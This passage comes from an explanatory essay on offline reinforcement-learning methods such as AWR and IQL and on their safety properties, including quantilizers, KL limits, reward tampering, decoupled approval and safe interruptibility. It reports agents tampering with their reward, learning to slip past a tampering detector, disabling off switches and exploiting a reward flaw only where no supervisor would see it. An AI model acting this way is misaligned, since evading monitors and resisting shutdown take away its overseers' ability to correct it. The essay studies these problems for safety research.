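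They advise collecting data that covers many states, even if its quality is somewhat lower, and always preferring DDPG+BC to AWR. The experiments support this only for continuous actions. With a finite list of actions, DDPG+BC has no straightforward definition, and an agent could just pick the action with the highest critic score. The ranking therefore does not carry over directly to language models, whose actions are tokens.

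Newer work has changed the actors more than the ranking of the methods. Many recent systems use a flow policy, a network that turns random noise into an action over several small steps. Unlike the single-number oven controller, a flow policy can represent two different good actions without averaging them. *GoldenStart* (2026) includes flow versions of all three methods among its baselines. *Guided Flow Policy* (2025), citing Park and colleagues, still describes maximising the critic with an imitation term as the best-performing and most scalable approach.

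With a flow policy, the critic's gradient has to pass back through every small step that generates an action, and weighted regression avoids this. *Flow-Based Policy for Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the choice a trade-off between simple computation and efficient use of the critic. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) uses AWR because it restricts the actor to the range of recorded actions and avoids scoring unfamiliar ones. The paper's critic estimates only the values of states, so it scores an action by how much the value rose afterwards. In a task with random outcomes, the actor then learns from luck as well as the critic's foresight, because an action gets credit for a fortunate next state that it did not cause.

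### The safety case for staying close to the data

AWR's actor cannot move far from the recorded data, even where its critic assigns high value to doing so. This lowers AWR's benchmark scores, but it might be an advantage if the critic has learned to value something harmful, because the actor cannot adopt an exploit that is absent from the data.

The most precise version of this idea is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer ranks actions by their estimated value and picks at random from the top fraction q of a trusted distribution. With q = 0.1, it picks from the top tenth, so no action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. The expected amount of any harm also rises by at most a factor of ten, so a disaster that almost never happens under the trusted distribution remains very unlikely. This holds even if the value estimates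 are badly wrong and nobody knows which actions are harmful.

A KL limit gives a looser guarantee of the same kind. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) relies on a known result that the KL divergence between two policies bounds the difference in their expected returns or costs. It adds that even a small divergence from an expert may have serious consequences.

Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that the starting point, imitating people, is probably safe. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. A program that seized control and then let humanity die out would therefore be a very poor imitation of a person. More training makes an imitator harder to distinguish from a person, so it should also make such an outcome less likely.

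Cohen and Hutter defend this against six objections, including Hubinger's worry about deceptive alignment. One objection holds that a very good predictor must decide what to attend to, that the part making those decisions will have accuracy as its goal, and that taking over the world would serve that goal, as it would most others. They reply that those internal decisions have never had a visible effect outside the computation, so the simplest adequate model of their consequences extends only to the end of the prediction, and the part that decides would have no reason to consider anything later. They argue from simplicity and offer no experiment, but the burden of proof seems to lie with those who expect a good imitator to do something no human has done.

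The strongest case for an advantage-weighted actor combines three arguments. The recorded data contains no catastrophe, the regression cannot add an action that the data lacks, and the temperature and clipping limit how much more often the actor repeats any recorded action.

### An exploit in one per cent of the data

This case depends on what the record contains and how strongly the weights favour it. Suppose 1% of the recorded actions in some state are an exploit, an action that earns a high return in a way the designer did not intend. The exploit has an advantage of 5, and the other actions all have the same advantage as each other. Since advantages average to zero, theirs must be −0.05/0.99, or about −0.05.

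At a temperature of 1, the exploit has a weight of e⁵ ≈ 148 and the others have a weight of about 0.95. The new probability of the exploit is

0.01 × 148 / (0.01 × 148 + 0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 0.61

One round of supervised learning has turned a rare accident into the most common choice. The outcome depends heavily on the settings:

| Method | Probability of the exploit after one fit |
|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 1% |
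| Advantages clipped to ±2, temperature 1 | 7% |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.1 | 10% |
| Temperature 0.05, weights capped at 20 | 36% |
| Temperature 1, no clipping | 61% |
| Temperature 0.05, no cap | Almost 100% |

The cap of 20 on the weights lets the exploit's probability rise 36-fold because the other actions' weights fall below 1. A quantilizer would need a q of about 0.016 to match the probability that unclipped AWR gives the exploit at a temperature of 1. But if the exploit made up only 0.01% of the record, the same unclipped fit would raise its probability to only about 1.5%.

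Clipping holds the exploit's share to 7% when there is a single fit to a fixed dataset. If the actor collects fresh data after each fit, the share under clipping rises to about 46% in the second round and 98% in the third.

Small changes can also add up over a long plan. Suppose an undesired plan takes ten decisions, and in each state the move that continues it makes up 10% of the recorded actions and has an advantage of 2. At a temperature of 1, one fit raises the probability of each move only about fivefold, to 51%, but raises the chance of completing the plan from one in ten billion to about one in 900. This requires a critic that credits every move in the plan. IQL's critic might do this with τ near 1, but a critic of the recorded policy would not.

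This would add little to the KL divergence that AWR limits, because that divergence is averaged over recorded states, which almost never include the later states of the plan. A quantilizer that picks whole plans would be safer, since it could make the plan at most 1/q times as likely. A quantilizer that picks one move at a time has the same weakness as AWR.

Cohen and Hutter's argument also concerns imitation of people. AWR's data often comes from earlier versions of the actor, which are not trained to behave like people. Even with human data, the regression imitates a reweighted version of the person's behaviour. The argument applies almost unchanged at a high temperature, but at a low one the actor is closer to a maximiser choosing from human actions.

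### When the trusted policy is only a model

A KL penalty holds an agent close to a reference policy, which is often a model trained to predict a trusted person. Reinforcement learning for language models usually includes this kind of penalty. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that when the reference policy is such a model, the penalty may fail to keep a capable agent close to how the person would act.

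Suppose a teacher never ignores a student, but a model of the teacher gives that action a probability of 1% because the training data can't rule it out. An agent that ignores students 1% of the time has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the teacher. Good imitation doesn't prevent this, because training penalises an imitator far more for missing things the teacher does than for giving a small probability to things the teacher never does.

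The main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about the person and gives simpler ones more weight. Each hypothesis has a variant that behaves identically until some unprecedented event, then switches to maximising reward. The data fit both equally well, since the event has never happened. If the variant takes 20 more bits to describe, the imitator must give it at least 2⁻²⁰ (about one millionth) as much weight as the original. An agent that switches to maximising reward after the event therefore has a total divergence from the imitator of at most 20 bits, or about 14 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms).

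More training data barely helps, because the agent only has to wait for something new that is simple to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows extremely slowly.

Experiments tested parts of this argument with Mixtral, an open language model, playing both a teacher and a student. The teacher was trained with reinforcement learning and rewarded for positive sentiment in the student's replies. Its total divergence from the original model was limited to either 10 or 20 nats per conversation. With the 20-nat limit, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, and the sentiment model scored each empty reply as neutral, worth 0.5. Starting the silence used much of the allowed divergence, but the original model then predicted more silence, so continuing it added almost none.

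The 10-nat agent managed the same trick only some of the time. Another language model compared transcripts and still judged the original model better than the 10-nat agent in 85% of pairs and better than the 20-nat agent in 89%. A divergence of 10 nats is enough for an agent to do in every conversation something that the original model does in about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly says nothing to a student in even that share of real conversations, so the agent had probably moved further from human behaviour than from the original model.

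The experiment is small, with seven runs, one of which was discarded because the agent learned too little. It also doesn't test the theorem's requirement that reward-maximising behaviour be simple in general, because silence is simple for reasons other than its reward. The result does show that a large change in behaviour can require little divergence. In the earlier example, the actor that uses the exploit 61% of the time diverges from its data by about 2.2 nats in that state, and an actor that always used it would diverge by only 4.6 nats.

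AWR on a fixed record avoids part of this problem because its regression only reweights what the person did, while the agent in the experiment could try anything to which the model gave some probability. If the recorded teacher never falls silent, reweighting can't teach the actor to fall silent. This protection weakens once the actor collects its own data, because it will eventually try an action outside the record, and the next round can give that action a high weight.

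Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator as a reference. It keeps every sufficiently plausible hypothesis about the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If one plausible hypothesis gives zero probability to the teacher ignoring students, so does the imitator, and an agent with a finite KL divergence from the imitator can never ignore them. The imitator's probabilities then add up to less than 1, and it uses the remainder to ask for help. With high probability, a KL limit towards this imitator is at least as strict as one towards the person. But nobody knows how to compute this limit for a realistic model, and it might also keep the agent from performing well above the human level.

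### Keeping the critic after training

AWR uses the critic only during training and deploys the actor alone. SfBC also uses the critic at deployment, to select one of several actions sampled from the actor. *Value Flows* (2025) does the same in its offline experiments, with a flow policy trained by imitation as the actor.

If 1% of the imitator's proposals are the exploit and the critic scores it highest, the agent uses it whenever it appears among the candidates. With N candidates, this happens with probability 1 − 0.99ᴺ:

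| Candidates | Probability of the exploit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 3 | 3% |
| 32 | 28% |
| 100 | 63% |

So the single unclipped AWR fit above had about the same effect as choosing from 94 candidates. In both cases the critic can only select among actions the imitator could produce, and no action becomes more than N times as likely as it was under the imitator, where N is the number of candidates.

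Park and colleagues also tried methods that remove this limit. One, which they call on-the-fly policy extraction, takes the actor's proposed action and moves it in the direction that raises the critic's score:

a ← a + β ∇ₐQ(s, a)

Here β is a step size, not a temperature. If an AWR actor outputs 216 degrees for the oven, this step could raise the setting above 220, outside the recorded range, which the regression that trained the actor could not do. Another method keeps updating the actor's parameters from the frozen critic as the agent encounters new states. Both methods outperformed ordinary IQL and SfBC on many of the eight tasks tested, often by a wide margin. A designer who chose AWR to stay near the data would lose that safeguard by adding either method.

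Keeping the critic at deployment also means that a safety argument has to cover the actor and critic together. An actor that has learned only habits, or that only tries to imitate, may have no tendency to choose actions for their long-term effects. But if a critic picks among its proposals, the deployed system does choose actions that way. For example, suppose the delivery robot's actor had only habits but its critic had learned to value a plant. With the critic choosing, the robot would head for the moved plant whenever the actor happened to propose a turn in that direction.

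A critic can affect results even when its predictions are inaccurate. Larchenko's system generates two or three candidate movements, each about a second long, and executes the one with the best predicted change in the chance of success. If every candidate looks harmful, it generates a larger batch. In all of Larchenko's tests, these predictions had practically zero correlation with actual outcomes, yet choosing among two or three candidates consistently beat taking the first. Choosing among more than three brought no further gain. Larchenko suspects that the candidates are usually equally good, and that the choice matters only at rare moments when they differ sharply. If so, the critic's influence is concentrated in a few decisions, and an average over all decisions would be a poor measure of how much it controls.

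A separate critic makes oversight easier in practice because a designer can log its scores, reduce the number of candidates, or switch it off to see what the actor does alone. Once regression has built the critic's influence into the actor's parameters, removing it requires further training.

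## When the actor can influence its own weights

Ngo's equivalence between myopic and ordinary training holds only if the agent cannot affect its own training. IQL meets this condition when it trains on a fixed record, because the data were complete before training began. AWR in its original form violates it, because each version of the actor collects data that help determine the weights for later versions.

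### Fixed data and fresh data

| | IQL on a fixed record | AWR with fresh data |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Other policies produced all of them before training | The current actor adds about 2,000 steps in each round |
| Critic | Fits its values to the same record throughout | Fits its values to a buffer that includes the new steps |
| Weights | Depend on the record and the critic | Also depend on what earlier versions of the actor did |
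| Actor | Copies the weighted actions, with no effect on the critic | Copies the weighted actions, then collects the next batch |

Suppose a robot bakes bread, and a kitchen scale measures its reward. In the first step the robot can bake a loaf, for a reward of 1, or reset the scale, for a reward of 0. In the second step it can only bake, for a measured reward of 3 if it has reset the scale and 1 if it hasn't. With a discount factor of 0.9, the measured return is 1.9 for baking first and 2.7 for resetting first. At a temperature of 0.4, one fit of the actor multiplies the odds of resetting by e^(0.8/0.4) = e² ≈ 7.4.

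| Probability of resetting | At the start | Fit 1 | Fit 2 | Fit 3 | Fit 4 | Fit 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed record without resets | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed record with 0.1% resets | 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Fresh data in each round | 0.1% | 0.7% | 5% | 29% | 75% | 96% |

On a fixed record, resetting becomes more common only in the first fit, and only if the record already contains resets. With fresh data, as in the take-or-wait task, the increases accumulate over rounds. An accidental reset can start the process, since at a rate of 0.1% the first 2,000 steps would contain about one.

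Online training is useful for the same reason. Kostrikov and colleagues trained IQL agents on fixed data, then continued training with a million steps of the agents' own experience. The score on a task where a simulated hand has to move an object rose from 0.0 to 31.0, and the total for the six AntMaze tasks rose from 370.1 to 473.7. The agents could improve on the behavior in the fixed data because their own successes were added to the training data, and successful tampering would be added in the same way.

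However, a fixed record may already contain tampering, and IQL can learn from very few examples. In a small maze, Kostrikov and colleagues trained it on one optimal route and 99 episodes of random movement, and its critic still learned values close to the optimal ones. A company that retrains its actor every month on logs from the deployed version also has a slower version of the online loop.

### Does tampering matter in practice?

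Ngo acknowledged that tampering separates myopic from ordinary training in principle. With a discount factor of 0, each fit would divide the odds of resetting by about 12. The same would happen if a person scored both actions in advance and knew that the second loaf was really worth 1. But if a program calculates the scores from measured returns, as in AWR, resetting gets the higher score again.

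Ngo still thought the difference would matter little in practice. A supervisor who noticed the false readings would change the rewards, and a supervisor who watched ordinary training carefully could notice anything that would be noticeable during myopic training. At most, myopic training might force supervisors to pay attention.

Shah argued that people are generally better at approving actions than at specifying rewards, and he saw tampering as an example. Someone who sees the robot reach for the scale can disapprove at once, without working out how the later readings would change.

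*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar, Ngo and colleagues, 2020) tests both kinds of training in an environment where tampering is easy. It starts with an agent that maximises approval with a discount factor of zero. This agent has no reason to tamper with later feedback, but it can still gain by tampering with the feedback on its present action.

### Asking about a different action

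Decoupled approval removes this remaining incentive by drawing two actions independently from the same policy at each step. The agent carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other, which Uesato and colleagues call the query. Training then changes only the probability of the query.

Suppose that in the bakery, baking deserves an approval of 1 and resetting the scale deserves 0, but a reset adds 10 to whatever score arrives at that step. An agent that gets feedback on the action it carries out receives 1 for baking and 10 for resetting, so it learns to reset. If the query is instead chosen separately from the action, and the agent resets the scale 20% of the time, each query gets an average bonus of 2, whichever action it is about. Baking then scores 3 on average and resetting scores 2, which keeps the difference of 1 that the supervisor intended.

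The proof for policy gradients follows the same reasoning. Let δ(s, k) be the true approval of query k, and let c be the amount that tampering adds to it. The update is proportional to

(δ(s, k) + c) ∇ log π(k|s)

The size of c depends on the action the agent carried out, and k is independent of that action, so the average of c ∇ log π(k|s) is the average of c times the average of ∇ log π(k|s). The second average is zero, for the same reason that subtracting V(s) leaves a policy gradient unchanged, so on average the agent learns as if nobody had tampered. Uesato and colleagues prove that in a version based on Q-learning, the differences between the learned values approach the differences in true approval. This version must correct for how often the agent asks about each action.

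Both proofs assume that tampering adds the same amount to the score for every query in a given state. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the score only for queries about themselves. For example, a robot might persuade its supervisor that resetting scales is good practice. The proofs also require the approval to be accurate, and a supervisor may find it harder to judge an action whose results nobody will see.

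The idea should carry over to AWR's exponential weights, although Uesato and colleagues did not test this. Since

exp((δ + c)/β) = exp(δ/β) × exp(c/β)

an independent c multiplies the average weight of every query in the state by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. A cap on the weights would weaken the preference for the better query but would not reverse it. AWR as Peng and colleagues designed it has no such protection, because each weight belongs to the action that the agent carried out and comes from the rewards that followed.

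### What the apple-gathering agents did

The experiments took place in REALab, a simulated 3D world where feedback reaches the agent through physical objects. The distance between two blocks represents the score, so an agent can change its score by moving a block. In the main task, agents gathered small apples worth 1 each and could open a door to a large apple worth 10. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the observed score ever differed from the true one by more than 10.

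| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary training with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary training with rewards out of reach | 6% | 14.8 |

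The agent in the last row had no incentive to tamper, so its 6% rate presumably came from accidental collisions with the blocks. The policy-gradient agent with decoupled approval matched that rate.

Agents that maximised approval without decoupling tampered only when they came across the blocks on their way to the apples. Myopic training could therefore prevent tampering on its own if every opportunity to tamper lay far from the best route. Uesato and colleagues warn that this is less likely when one action covers a lot of activity, such as an instruction that another program carries out over many steps.

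The results count against Ngo's view that the distinction matters little, at least where the agent can easily reach the feedback. The detector results are especially relevant to the claim that supervisors would notice tampering. The detector, a neural network trained on labelled examples, caught every previously unseen tampering episode by an ordinary agent. But an agent trained against the detector learned to move each block a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

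However, the approval agents had an advantage besides their short horizon. Their approval came from a network that had learned the task from the true rewards, while the ordinary agent had only rewards that it could corrupt. The drop from 78% to 26% or 18% therefore combines the effects of myopic training and better information. Comparing approval with and without decoupling separates the causes better, though it uses only two random seeds per agent.

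### Learning from interruptions

An agent can also influence its training by avoiding the people who interrupt it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes inside or get more reward by fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person has to shut it down and carry it in. The robot may learn to stay inside because the interruptions make outdoor work look less valuable.

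Suppose sorting earns a reward of 0.6 and ends the episode. Going outside earns 0, and fetching a box at the next step earns 1, or 0 if a person interrupts. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no interruptions, going outside is worth 0.9, which is better than sorting. If interruptions count as part of the task and happen half the time, going outside is worth 0.45, which is worse than sorting.

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change to the robot's own actions, so the data look as if the robot had decided to shut down. Whether this affects what the robot learns depends on the learning rule. Q-learning calculates the value of being outside from the best action there, fetching the box, so its estimate for going outside stays at 0.9. Sarsa, another temporal-difference method, uses the action that actually came next. Half the time that was a shutdown, so its estimate falls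 to 0.45.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning eventually behaves as if nobody would interrupt it again, provided it continues to try every action in every state. Sarsa does not, but a small change makes it do so. After an interruption, the modified version draws the next action in its target from the agent's own policy instead of using the one the person imposed. Both versions of Sarsa have the same discount factor as Q-learning, so a long horizon does not by itself make an agent avoid interruption. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that adjust a policy directly, such as REINFORCE, can also be made to behave as if nobody would interrupt them again.

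Kostrikov and colleagues describe IQL as covering the range from Sarsa, at τ = 0.5, to Q-learning, as τ approaches 1. This suggests how an IQL critic would treat interruptions in its data. If half the recorded actions outside are worth 1 and half 0, the expectile is τ. Going outside is then worth 0.9τ, which is more than the 0.6 from sorting when τ is above two thirds.

That calculation assumes the log stores a shutdown as the robot's action. If the log instead stores the action the robot intended, it contains attempts to fetch a box, half of which earned 1 and the rest 0. IQL averages over outcomes like these, so going outside is worth 0.45 at any τ, and the robot learns to stay in. How the log records shutdowns could therefore determine whether an offline actor learns to avoid its supervisors.

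### Changes to the agent's actions

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike et al., 2017) relates this difference to the division between off-policy methods, which can learn about one policy from another's data, and on-policy methods, which learn about the policy they follow. On this account, off-policy methods such as Q-learning are safe to interrupt, while Sarsa and policy gradients are not unless modified.

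Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that this division does not predict the behaviour. Their "virtual Sarsa" takes the next action in its target from the agent's current policy, much like the modified Sarsa above. It is on-policy but ignores changes to its actions, as Q-learning does. "Empirical Sarsa" uses the action that actually occurred and accounts for later changes. The behaviour depends on the equation that the learned values have to satisfy.

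One of their tests lets an agent choose whether to do a task in simulation or in reality. Honest work earns a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 more in either place. Before the agent can act in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the agent exploits the flaw there, the supervisor replaces its real action with an abort, which carries a penalty of 3.

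Each method reached the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa chose reality and tried to exploit the flaw both there and in simulation, so the supervisor caught them every time. Empirical Sarsa predicted a loss in reality and exploited the flaw in simulation instead. An evolution strategy, which varies whole policies and keeps those with the highest total reward, learned to avoid exploiting the flaw in simulation and to exploit it in reality. Langlois and Everitt say Q-learning and virtual Sarsa are arguably preferable despite their low rewards, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

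In a gridworld where an agent could disable its off switch, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, while the other two algorithms disabled it. The same blindness can also do harm. In another gridworld, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, and the other two avoided it.

Langlois and Everitt did not test advantage-weighted methods, but the targets of the critics suggest the following matches, if the log stores the actions that actually occurred:

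| Critic | Later action that it values | Closest tested rule | Likely effect of recorded interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWR with full returns, or a one-step critic | The recorded one | Empirical Sarsa | Lowers the value of states where people intervene |
| AWAC | One from the current actor | Virtual Sarsa | Smaller, as far as the actor stops copying the interruptions |
| IQL with τ near 1 | Close to the best recorded one | Q-learning | Very small |

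If these matches hold, the most far-sighted critic in the table would give its actor the least incentive to avoid supervision, but it would also fail to account for recorded damage that looks like a change to the agent's actions.

### Hidden incentives at a discount factor of zero

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found that setting the discount factor to zero may not remove the reason to influence later steps, depending on the rest of the training process. They call an incentive hidden if a behaviour would improve performance but the learner acts as if it would not.

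One test of this is a version of the prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action, which it cannot see. Cooperating lowers the present reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1, so an agent trained only for the present reward should defect.

Agents trained by REINFORCE with a discount factor of zero almost never learned to cooperate. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. Each learner still maximised only its present reward, but selection favoured learners that had benefited from their own earlier cooperation. A designer who trains several AWR actors with a discount factor of zero, and keeps the one that earns the most reward after deployment, would add a similar form of selection.

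Q-learning with a discount factor of zero failed even without such selection. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated a step ago, which tends to raise its present reward, so the learned value of cooperation includes that benefit.

AWR's replay buffer could produce the same error, because it mixes data from many past actors. Suppose half the data comes from an actor that cooperates 90% of the time and half from one that cooperates 10% of the time. Then 82% of cooperative actions follow another cooperative action, but only 18% of defections do. Cooperating earns −0.18 on average and defecting earns −0.32, so AWR would reinforce cooperation even though its discount factor is zero. A fixed dataset from the same two actors would have the same effect, even though the new actor cannot influence it. Showing the actor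 and critic the previous action would solve the problem in this game, because defecting earns 0.5 more whichever action came before.

Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefits from its cooperation. In most settings, this brought cooperation close to the level seen without selection, but with ten learners and very frequent selection, cooperation remained as high as 20%. In a simulated news recommender, population-based training made predictions more accurate but also caused larger changes in users' interests and in the mix of users. Context swapping did not work well there.
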